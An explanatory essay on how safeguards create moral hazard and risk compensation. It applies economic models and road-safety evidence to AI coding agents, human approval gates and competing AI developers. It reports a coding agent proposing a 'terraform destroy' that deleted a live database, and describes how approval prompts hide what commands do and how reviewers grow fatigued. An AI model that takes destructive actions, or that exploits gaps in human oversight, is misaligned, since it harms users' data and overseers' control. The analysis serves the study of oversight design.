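# Why safety measures can create new moral hazards for the people implementing them

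## What a moral hazard is and how a safeguard can create one

A moral hazard is an incentive to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of any loss. Economists borrowed the term from insurers, who used it for the way a policy can make its holder careless. A safeguard is any device, rule, check or person added to a system to prevent or limit harm, and it can have a similar effect on the people who install and run it. An organisation may take more risks with a dangerous system because the safeguard exists. When the safeguard is a person, that person may also have to do the work of preventing harm and take the blame if harm occurs anyway, despite having little control over whether it does.

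One small example involves a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, described it in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to operate Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases according to a file listing what it manages. The agent had created some unwanted resources, and Grigorev told it to delete those without touching production, the live system his students used. Meanwhile, he brought over an archive from his old laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, which replaced the new list with the production list. Grigorev did not notice. When the agent suggested clearing everything with a single "terraform destroy", he agreed, and the command deleted the live database and its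 nightly backups. Amazon's cloud service had a hidden copy, which took a day to recover.

Grigorev blames himself and not Claude, since he approved the command. Earlier in the same job, he had also let the agent run with its permission prompts switched off. He teaches Terraform and the command was only two words long, but what it would destroy depended on a file he was not looking at. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that this gap in information was behind much of the misuse. An approval prompt shows a command but not its effects. In one of their examples, a project contains a malicious component whose build script reads the user's private login key, while the prompt shows only a routine instruction to build the project.

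Grigorev worked alone. He decided what the agent could reach, approved the command, and bore most of the consequences. In a company, these roles fall to different people. Suppose an engineer must approve each command before the agent may run it. A session can involve hundreds of commands, and the engineer cannot tell what most of them will do. When one of them destroys customers' data, the log shows that the engineer approved it. The engineer is the *operator*, the individual who supervises the system in use. The company is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use and decides how widely. The firm that designed and built the agent is the *developer*. An *approval gate* is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's agreement, and its *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it stops.

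### Insurance and hidden action

The term "moral hazard" became common among insurers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as private and social insurance spread in Europe and the United States. For example, a householder with fire insurance can't prevent lightning but can keep an eye on an oil lamp, and has less reason to do so once the insurer has promised to pay for the house.

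Kenneth Arrow brought moral hazard into modern economics with a 1963 article on medical care, and Mark Pauly responded with a short comment in 1968. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* recounts Pauly's argument that an insured patient who seeks more treatment shows "rational economic behavior" and no "moral perfidy". Everyone else who buys the insurance shares the cost of the extra treatment, so the patient has no reason to hold back. Complete insurance may therefore not be best even for people who dislike risk, a conclusion Arrow accepted. Similarly, a deployer can respond to a safeguard by taking more risk even if nobody in the company is wicked.

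Economists distinguish two kinds of moral hazard, which Econlib explains using health insurance. *Ex ante* moral hazard is taking less care beforehand, such as smoking more because insurance will cover the consequences. *Ex post* moral hazard is using more treatment afterwards because someone else pays. Safeguards mainly increase the *ex ante* kind.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the problem a general form that does not depend on insurance. An employer (the "principal") relies on a worker (the "agent", a person in this literature). The worker chooses an effort level $a$, which the employer cannot see. Effort and luck together produce an outcome $x$, which both can see, so the worker's pay $s(x)$ can depend only on the outcome. Holmstrom shows that the best available contract satisfies

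$$\frac{G'(x-s(x))}{U'(s(x))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}$$

The left side is the value of one more unit of money to the employer, $G'$, divided by its value to the worker, $U'$. On the right, $\lambda$ reflects the least the worker will accept, $f(x,a)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ given effort $a$, and $f_a$ is the change in that probability as effort rises. If the employer could see effort, the last term would drop out, and the employer and worker would share good and bad luck according to their tolerance for risk. Holmstrom proves that $\mu$ is positive when effort is hidden, so pay has to fall after outcomes that suggest slacking and rise after outcomes that suggest work, even though luck affects both.

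Holmstrom's worked example is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long the machine will run on average. When the employer can see his effort, the repairman works at level 1 for flat pay of ¼. When the employer can see only the date of the breakdown, effort falls to ½, and pay starts at 1/16 for a machine that fails at once and rises the longer it runs. The repairman can therefore lose money through bad luck alone. Holmstrom writes that the agent must "carry excess responsibility for the outcome", and he treats this as a real loss caused by not being able to observe what people do.

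The remedy is to gather more information about effort, because even imperfect information can make both sides better off. A log that records only a click on "approve" adds very little, because the entry is the same whether the engineer studied the command or approved it without checking it.

### Risk compensation and the moral crumple zone

*Risk compensation* is riskier behaviour in response to a safeguard, which offsets some or all of the safeguard's benefit, or even outweighs it. The usual example is a driver who puts on a seat belt and then drives faster. Unlike moral hazard, risk compensation can occur when nobody else bears the consequences. The driver who speeds up on an empty road is still compensating, even though only the driver can get hurt.

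Suppose a coding agent issues four destructive commands in every 1,000, and an approval gate catches three of the four. A deployer that keeps running 1,000 commands goes from four accidents to one. If it feels safer with the gate and runs 4,000 commands, it is back to four accidents, and at 6,000 it has six, more than before it installed the gate. Running 6,000 could still be sensible if the deployer bears the losses from all six accidents and values the extra work more. Risk compensation also becomes moral hazard when the deployer gets the benefit of the extra work and someone else bears the losses.

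That somebody else may be the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the human can instead absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. She develops the idea from accidents such as the Three Mile Island meltdown and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Press coverage and the structure of the system can produce this result without anyone planning it. She doesn't think it always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians. She focuses on public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States,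 and leaves aside theories of legal liability.

Blaming people for outcomes can be justified, since on Holmstrom's account it is how an employer gets care from someone it cannot watch. But he assumes that effort changes the probability of each outcome. If the prompt hides what a command will do, so that even close reading would not reveal the danger, then $f_a$ is zero and the last term of the formula vanishes. Making the operator's fate depend on the outcome then exposes the operator to risk without producing any extra care. Most real approvals presumably lie between this extreme and full control, and Grigorev, for example, thinks he could have checked.

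### How an approver becomes the deployer's insurance

A safeguard can therefore go wrong in two independent ways. First, whoever decides how much risk to run may take more because the safeguard exists. A better brake can have this effect as easily as a human reviewer. Second, when the safeguard is a person, that person receives the work and the blame, which can happen even if the deployer takes no extra risk.

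The two effects combine when the operator takes blame that would otherwise have fallen on the deployer, which protects the deployer much as insurance would. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance each year of an accident costing $1 million, and a separate test environment, costing $20,000 a year, would cut the chance to 1%. The expected saving is $40,000 a year, so a company that bears the whole loss should buy it. Now suppose customers and regulators blame the engineer who approved the command, so the company bears only 40% of the loss. Its expected saving drops to $16,000, which is less than the test environment costs, so it no longer has a financial reason to buy it. The accident remains five times as likely as it would be with the test environment, because a human approver is there to take the blame.

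*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same argument from the economics of accident law. When several parties could each reduce a harm and a rule leaves one of them free of liability, that party has an incentive to spend too little on prevention. The book argues that current rules expose the supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error.

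An ordinary insurer charges a premium and can make the policyholder bear part of each loss through a deductible, which Holmstrom derives from the formula above. An engineer told to approve commands usually has no comparable way to charge the deployer for the risk or make it bear a share. But the engineer's cover is only partial, which is an important limit on the argument. A company that loses its own database bears that loss whoever takes the blame. Only the part of the loss that follows blame, such as damage to reputation, can move to the operator. The insurance effect is therefore likely to be strongest where outsiders suffer the direct harm, and weak where the deployer does.

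An outage at Amazon is the sort of event in which this might happen. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the outage hit the company's cloud division in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Amazon replied that the interruption was small, affecting one service in one region, and that its cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added safeguards, including mandatory review by a second engineer before anyone gets access to production. Gizmodo noted that Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use Kiro over outside tools. Amazon may well be right about the cause, and it fairly points out that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. But the term "user error" doesn't identify who set the access controls or who decided how much the agent could do with them, and part of the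 remedy was another human check. The public record does not establish that anyone took unfair blame, or that Amazon spent less on safety because of it.

In the economist's sense, then, the hazard lies with the deployer, and the operator bears the consequences. The operator is also tempted to approve commands without checking them. Here the hidden action is the operator's, because the deployer cannot see whether the operator has read a command. Reading it properly takes time, and the data at stake may belong to someone else. Fear of blame discourages careless approval, though perhaps only weakly when nearly every request is harmless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this temptation in practice. In its survey of 203 programmers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action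 without close review.

However, people don't always choose to approve requests unread. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, most of them harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and so is poor evidence of growing trust. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having information that should lead one to reject it. It can affect even an alert operator who reads the output in full.

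The operator does not control all the causes of either lapse. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias depends partly on design, which the developer controls, and partly on individual, organisational and other factors, which it assigns to the deployer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that all these parties should share the work of oversight, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. A deployer that sends more commands through the gate may also wear down the person reviewing them, and the steady three-in-four catch rate in the arithmetic above would then be too high.

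### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models show what is possible. Holmstrom's repairman slackens because Holmstrom assumes that he dislikes effort and that his employer cannot see how hard he works. The model cannot show how many workplaces fit those assumptions.

*Don't blame me* (2026) compared separate groups of people monitoring an autonomous delivery drone to examine how decision support affects an overseer's moral responsibility. The concern behind the study was that restricting what overseers can do may improve safety but make them scapegoats rather than supervisors. If researchers assign people to groups at random and vary only the support, they can attribute a difference in responsibility to it. But participants do not stand to lose their jobs over a crashed drone, and monitoring one for an afternoon is unlikely to reproduce the boredom of doing so for a year.

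Usage records and accident reports come from real work. Logs can show how often operators approve and how fast, but not whether a quick approval came from trust, tiredness or a deadline. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected establish that agents destroy files and show how, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Accident investigations are also biased towards failures, but they can reconstruct who knew what, and who could have acted, in more detail than logs usually provide.

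The insurance effect is the hardest to detect with any of these methods because it concerns precautions that nobody took. To observe it directly, a researcher would have to know whether the company in the example would have paid for the test environment if no engineer had been approving the commands.

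## Formal models in which a safeguard raises total risk

In several formal models of how much risk a company takes, total risk is higher with a safeguard than without it. Each result depends on assumptions about what people want, what they know and who moves first, and often no longer holds if one of these assumptions changes.

### How much extra use cancels a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard has catch rate $d$. It leaves a share $1-d$ of the harm from each unit of use. If the deployer then multiplies its use by $g$, total harm becomes $g(1-d)$ times what it was before the safeguard, so harm rises once

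$$g>\frac{1}{1-d}$$

With the approval gate that caught three out of four destructive commands, harm returns to its old level when use reaches four times the original. Experiments on reviewers have found catch rates of 13.6% and 89%. Harm returns to its old level after about a 16% increase in use at $d=0.136$, but only at about nine times the original use at $d=0.89$.

A deployer is in the worst position when its reviewers catch 13.6% but it believes they catch 89%. If it triples its use on that belief, it expects a third of the original harm but gets 2.6 times the original harm. If it expands use ninefold, expecting harm only to return to its original level, harm is nearly eight times what it was before the safeguard.

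The calculation assumes that additional commands are no more dangerous than the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a deployer responds to a gate by giving the agent new permissions. If the new commands touch the production system and are three times as likely to be destructive, a gate that catches three in four dangerous commands breaks even at twice the original use, not four times. The calculation also assumes a fixed catch rate. If reviewers who caught 75% of the dangerous commands among 1,000 catch only 50% among 2,000, doubling the volume brings back the original four accidents. The calculation can also overstate the added harm, because the extra commands may replace work that engineers used to do by hand, which had accidents of its own.

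None of this tells us whether a deployer will expand that far. For that we need some account of what the deployer wants.

### One decision-maker

In the best-known account, Peltzman (1975) argued that safety regulation had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. His driver values time, partly because time can earn money. Driving faster saves time but makes a crash more likely, so the driver speeds up until saving another minute is no longer worth the added danger. A seat belt reduces the harm a crash would do to the driver, who then chooses to drive faster. There are then more crashes, each less harmful to the people inside the car, and pedestrians and cyclists are no better protected than before.

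This reasoning gives the direction of the driver's response but not its size, which depends on how much the driver values the minutes saved and whether the driver notices the added protection. Peltzman based his claim of a full offset on data. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong recount how his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without belts and could find no benefit from the regulation. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* questions that conclusion, noting that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths among vehicle occupants.

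The economist Philip Trammell has worked out when the offset should be partial, complete or more than complete. His example is a single AI developer. It takes the amount of safety work, $S$, as given, and chooses $C$, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. Deployment can end in catastrophe, and the probability of survival is

$$P=e^{-C/S}$$

The developer's payoff is $C+k$ if everyone survives and 0 if not. The constant $k$ therefore measures how much better the developer considers life without the AI than the catastrophe. The developer chooses $C$ to maximise $e^{-C/S}(C+k)$. A small increase in $C$ raises the payoff from survival by a proportion $1/(C+k)$ and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion $1/S$. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

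$$C=S-k$$

If $S$ is less than $k$, it deploys nothing.

Suppose that $k=1$ and that capability beyond $C=3$ is of no use to the developer or is out of its reach. The results are then:

| Safety work, $S$ | Capability chosen, $C$ | Probability of survival, $P$ | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 3.62 |

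At $S=1$ the technology is so dangerous that the developer doesn't deploy it, and everyone survives. Doubling $S$ to 2 makes deployment worthwhile, and the chance of survival drops to 61%. Doubling $S$ again to 4 doubles $C+1$, which triples $C$. Because capability grows faster than safety, the chance of survival drops to 47%. Capability is then at its limit of 3, so further safety work only lowers the risk. But the chance of survival doesn't return to 61% until $S=6$, and at $S=30$ there is still a 10% chance of catastrophe.

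Survival is therefore U-shaped in safety work, first falling and then rising as safety work increases. Trammell illustrates this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash, because pilots have little to gain from flying more recklessly.

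The last column of the table shows that the developer's expected payoff rises at every step, so accepting a 39% chance of catastrophe in exchange for $C=1$ is rational by its own standards. Safety work that raises $S$ from 1 to 4 leaves a bystander much worse off if they would die in the same catastrophe and gain nothing from $C$. The developer's behavior is therefore moral hazard in the economist's sense as well as risk compensation, because others bear part of the risk it takes.

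The offset is more than complete only if two conditions hold. First, the developer must prefer going without the technology to suffering the catastrophe ($k>0$). If it thinks the two equally bad, $k$ is zero and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does, until the developer reaches its limit. Second, concern for safety must be keeping the developer's $C$ well below the level it would otherwise choose. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up when someone makes its system safer. Whether AI developers now hold back for safety's sake is an empirical question.

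A developer may also be wrong about $S$. Suppose it starts at $S=2$ with $C=1$, then adopts a safeguard that it believes doubles its safety but that does nothing. It raises $C$ to 3, expecting a 47% chance of survival, but the true chance is $e^{-3/2}$, or 22%. The deployer with the imaginary 89% catch rate made the same mistake. Misperception can also reduce compensation, because a developer that underrates an improvement expands by less than the improvement would justify, and more of the benefit remains. If the developer always thinks its system is twice as safe as it is, survival is less likely at any given $S$ below the point where the developer reaches its limit, but this doesn't change whether more safety work helps or hurts in that range.

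These results don't depend on the exponential formula. Trammell shows that other formulas give the same answer as long as extra safety work lets the developer increase $C$ by some proportion without adding risk. Safety work may lack this property. For example, research that makes a modest system much safer but leaves the most powerful one as dangerous as before gives the developer a reason to stay with the modest one. The model also assumes that the developer responds immediately. In practice, the riskier system that a safety improvement encourages may come years later, and until then the improvement reduces risk with no offset. Because of such delays, and because his two conditions often fail, Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most fields. However, he leaves out the possibility that a developer cuts its own safety spending when outsiders do the work for it, which would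 further reduce the benefit of that work.

### What competition adds

Trammell's developer at least gets what it wants. With a rival, developers can end up taking more risk and gaining nothing from it.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values, and every company learns how to use it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before, because each company gave up its safety gain for better performance to beat the others. The case is based on a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe.

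Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out a closely related race in full. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance $p$ and safety $s$. With two developers, the first one's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

$$q_1=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

Safety $s$ is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance of no disaster. Safety falls as performance $p$ rises, in proportion to $p^{-\theta}$, where $\theta$ measures how sharply safety and performance conflict. The winner gets a prize worth 1. A disaster caused by either developer destroys the prize and costs each of them $d$ (not a catch rate here).

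In a simple example, $\theta=1$, so doubling performance halves the odds of safety. Each developer loses 1 if there is a disaster, computing power is free, and the only choices are standard performance and double. At standard performance, each developer's odds of safety are 6 to 1. Neither wants to double, because raising its chance of winning from a half to two thirds is not worth the added danger. The chance that neither causes a disaster is $(6/7)^2$, or about 73%.

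A safety breakthrough then raises each developer's odds of avoiding disaster by half, to 9 to 1. If neither reacted, the chance that both avoid disaster would be 81%. But each developer now does better by doubling performance, whatever the other does. When both double it, each one's odds fall to 4.5 to 1, and the chance that both avoid disaster is 67%, lower than before the breakthrough. Each still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.10 to almost zero, so both would have been better off without the breakthrough.

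The risk increases because the developers jump between two performance levels. If they can adjust performance smoothly and without limit, the same assumptions lead them to odds of exactly 5 to 1, however large the breakthrough, so the safety benefit is fully offset but risk does not rise. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app, likewise regards total loss of the benefit as a real possibility but a net rise in risk as an edge case. The net rise requires a safety improvement that works equally well at all performance levels and a particular formula for who wins, and the group thinks it "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

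The model also has a limit, called the performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers at the boundary can't convert safety into performance, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Developers well short of it may absorb a series of small improvements with no change in total safety until they reach the boundary. Oddly, this means safety research does the most good among companies that care little about safety, since they are already at the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that safer methods may encourage researchers to push the boundary outwards, which would allow compensation to continue.

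In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion about states. In their model, two states decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Making the technology safer can raise total risk at first, because a state may deploy a version it would otherwise have left alone. Past some level of safety, all further gains reduce risk. The more hostile the states are to each other, the lower that level is, because bitter enemies would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Even so, greater hostility either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

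Jensen and colleagues ask a more practical question: can a government or a cloud company make the race safer by changing the price of computing power? Cheaper computing helps a developer pay for safety, but it pays for performance as well. If safety grows with the power $\alpha$ of the computing spent on it, and performance with the power $\beta$, then multiplying both kinds of spending by $c$ multiplies the odds of safety by

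$$c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

For identical developers, cheaper computing reduces safety whenever $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, for example, four times as much computing power halves the odds of a safe outcome if $\theta=2$ and raises them by about 40% if $\theta=0.5$.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing computing for the more cautious developer often lowers safety if that developer is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals. A developer counts as more cautious if it believes safety is harder to achieve. The subsidy usually raises safety if the developer is much more cautious. A very large subsidy to one developer raises safety in any case, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can slow down. These results are numerical solutions of a model in which no developer can enter or leave the race and all of them know each other's circumstances.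 Jensen and colleagues also concede that there is far less evidence on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

People seem to behave somewhat like the developers in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. Participants chose it less often where their private risk was highest. This is consistent with risk compensation, in which people choose the unsafe option more often as their own risk falls. A stylised game is better evidence for the direction of this response than for its size among real companies.

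### A safety rule that lets another firm relax

Several firms usually contribute to one AI product, and a rule that binds one of them can change what the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two. An upstream firm builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to safety level $\beta_0$. A downstream firm then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety to $\beta_1$. Customers pay $r$ for each unit of final safety. The upstream firm gets a share $\delta$ of this revenue and the downstream firm gets the rest. Their profits are

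$$U_{\text{up}}=\delta r\beta_1-c_0\beta_0^2$$

$$U_{\text{down}}=(1-\delta)r\beta_1-c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Suppose $r=2$, the firms split the revenue evenly, and both cost coefficients, $c_0$ and $c_1$, are 0.5. Each unit of final safety then earns each firm 1. Without regulation, the upstream firm invests up to $\beta_0=1$, where the next unit of safety would cost it more than 1. The downstream firm adds one more unit for the same reason. Final safety is 2, and each firm earns 2, spends 0.5 and keeps 1.5.

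A regulator now requires the downstream firm to sell nothing with a safety level below 1.9. The firms already reach 2, but the rule changes what happens if the upstream firm does no safety work. A downstream firm starting from zero would otherwise stop at 1. Under the rule it goes on to 1.9, at a cost of 1.805, because the remaining profit of about 0.1 is still better than leaving the market. The upstream firm therefore invests nothing and earns 1.9, up from 1.5, while the safety level of the final product falls from 2 to 1.9.

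Either a stricter or a more lenient floor would have avoided this. Below 1.5, the upstream firm earns more by investing as before, so the floor has no effect. Between 1.5 and 2, it prefers to do nothing, and final safety falls to whatever the floor requires. The most damaging floor is just above 1.5, which reduces the product's safety by a quarter. Above 2, the floor works as the regulator intended until it becomes so strict that a firm gives up. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs like these, for every fixed split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the downstream firm backfires.

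In the paper, however, the firms bargain over the revenue split after they learn of the rule. In the paper's example, all the coefficients are 1, unregulated safety is 0.5, and the floor is 0.49. If the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit while just meeting the floor, the upstream firm gets about 88% of the revenue and cuts its effort only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the downstream firm makes no profit.

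In the same model, setting a minimum safety level for each firm can solve the problem. In the example with $r=2$, requiring the upstream firm to reach 2 and the downstream firm to reach 4 doubles final safety from 2 to 4 and raises each firm's profit from 1.5 to 2. Each firm benefits from the other's safety work, but neither can trust the other's promise to do more, and the two minimums make those promises binding. The authors suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

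*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing downstream firms. It finds that a minimum standard for the downstream firms either increases safety or changes nothing, and never reduces the provider's effort. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their use of quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on their shares before anyone invests, so an upstream firm that reduces its effort keeps its full share. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. A downstream firm that must meet a standard will pay less for an AI model that needs much more safety work, so the provider loses money by reducing its effort.

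Even in Tsoy's model, when a regulator makes the provider's model safer, the downstream firms cut their own safety work by the same amount, so the final product is no safer until they have nothing left to cut. The conclusion that nothing backfires also depends on perfect enforcement and covers only everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risks. Very strict standards may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use the model.

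Which model is closer to reality depends on the AI company's contract with its customers. If the company charges the same price however much checking customers have to do, Laufer and colleagues' result is a reasonable worry. If customers can negotiate or switch to a safer supplier, the company loses revenue when it neglects safety.

### When a second reviewer makes things worse

The obvious remedy for a reviewer who misses things is to add another. If one reviewer catches 60% of dangerous commands, two who work equally hard and make unrelated mistakes should catch 84%, since both must miss a command for it to get through. But suppose that each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 35%. Together they catch

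$$1-(0.65)^2=0.5775$$

or just under 58%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. The second reviewer is worth having only if each of them still catches more than about 37%.

Relaxing in this way is one of three problems that the political scientist Scott Sagan described in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards around its nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises his argument: people who share a task may shirk, a single fault may defeat all the backups at once, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected.

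Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that nobody noticed the error partly because there were so many reviewers, but a single case can't show that fewer would have done better.

Shared faults are easier to demonstrate. Suppose 30% of dangerous commands look harmless to anyone who reads the prompt, because the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. A reviewer who catches 60% of all dangerous commands then catches six in seven of the rest. A second, equally diligent reviewer raises the total to 69%, not the 84% expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent, and no number of reviewers can raise it past 70%. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement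 of System Reliability*, criticise programme managers who assume that a backup component halves the chance of failure. This assumption requires independent failures, which are rare, although Paté-Cornell and colleagues add that a backup generally reduces the chance of failure somewhat.

A shared fault can limit the benefit of a backup, but it makes matters worse only if the backup brings a new danger. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that can catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of a fatal fire, and the plane can fly on any one engine. With one engine, about 101 flights in 10,000 end in disaster. With two engines, about three do. With four, the number rises to about four, because the chance that all the engines stop was already tiny and each new engine adds a chance of fire. In a guard force, the equivalent of a fire is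 a guard who secretly works for the attackers.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three problems in facilities that began with too few guards and added more over several years. Infiltration made the system backfire. Security improved at first and then declined, because the number of guards outgrew the managers' ability to supervise them and the managers responded by hiring still more. When the managers' capacity to supervise grew along with the guard force, the system did not backfire.

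In the simulation, shirking alone caused waste but no lasting loss of security, because the managers kept hiring until they felt secure. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when there are 20% more guards than necessary, and to 55% when there are twice as many as necessary. On those figures, adding the first 20% reduces total protection by 16%, and doubling the force raises it by only 10%. A company that adds one reviewer and then stops could be left with less protection than it had before.

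The third problem is risk compensation, which Sagan calls overcompensation. Managers in the simulation opened new risky facilities when security seemed good, but this alone did not cause backfiring either. That is unsurprising, because the managers are assumed to have a target level of security and to stop expanding when they see that they are well below it. They therefore use up their safety gains but take on little risk beyond that. Trammell's developer has no such target and accepts whatever risk the rewards justify. Overcompensation did cause harm when combined with infiltration. Over a longer period, managers kept expanding until security was barely adequate, and even weak attackers eventually became a serious threat.

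Ghaffarzadegan had no data on real guard forces and chose the numbers for the simulation, so it tests Sagan's logic but not his facts. Other specialists object to the argument itself. Yellman thinks Sagan overstates the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubts that an extra guard counts as a backup, because one guard can't necessarily do another's job.

Norman adds a fourth problem that none of these models includes. When a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers defeat it by propping open the locked door or writing down the long password. Alexey Grigorev did much the same when he let his coding agent run with its permission prompts switched off. If engineers switch off the three-in-four approval gate for 40% of their commands, it catches only 45% of the dangerous ones, and the break-even point falls from 4 times the original use to 1.8 times. A deployer that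 has expanded to 4 times its original use, believing it is no worse off, then has more than twice as many accidents as before it had the gate.

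## Measured changes in behaviour after a safety measure arrives

Most research measuring how people respond to safeguards has been done on roads, where police record crashes and insurers record claims. Riskier driving seems to have offset much of the benefit of some safety measures, but researchers have detected no such loss for others.

### Seat belts

Peltzman's claim of a full offset rested on American accident data from 1947 to 1972. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman also found the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. His estimate of deaths without regulation allowed for income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. Such an estimate depends heavily on which influences it includes, and in 1984 Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis with data up to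 1981 and added others, such as truck traffic and the weight of cars. They also found signs of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to cancel the lives saved inside cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on whether preventive HIV drugs encourage riskier behaviour, calls Peltzman's results "proven to be erroneous". That seems fair about the size of the effect he found but too strong about its direction.

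Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test because they start on a known date, which in Britain was 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin, whose study Vrolix summarises, tracked monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. After the law took effect, they found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes for the increases. Evans and Graham found a similar pattern across the 50 American states between 1975 and 1987. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

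These percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 80 of every 100 people killed on the roads were in cars and 20 were not, an 8% fall in the first group would save about six lives, and a 10% rise in the second would add two deaths. The added deaths would offset about a third of the belts' benefit, and they would be among people whom belts don't protect.

Pedestrian deaths are only indirect evidence of how belted drivers behave, and researchers have interpreted the same British figures differently. Adams compared vehicles covered by the law with those that were not, and found that the covered vehicles' share of fatal crashes had grown. Shannon and Szatmari found that part of the increase in casualties disappeared once they allowed for mileage. Dulisse then argued that both analyses included irrelevant data, and put the increase in injured pedestrians and cyclists at 7 to 13%.

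Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had better data than most earlier researchers because they knew how many people actually wore belts in each American state, as well as when each law began. They also accounted for the possibility that people may buckle up more where the roads are more dangerous, which can make belts look useless. They found that belt use reduces total deaths, though by much less than the US government's estimate, and they found no significant support for risk compensation. Anderson and colleagues replicated the study in 2023 with 22 more years of data. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the replication as a success in its replication atlas, with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths where police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

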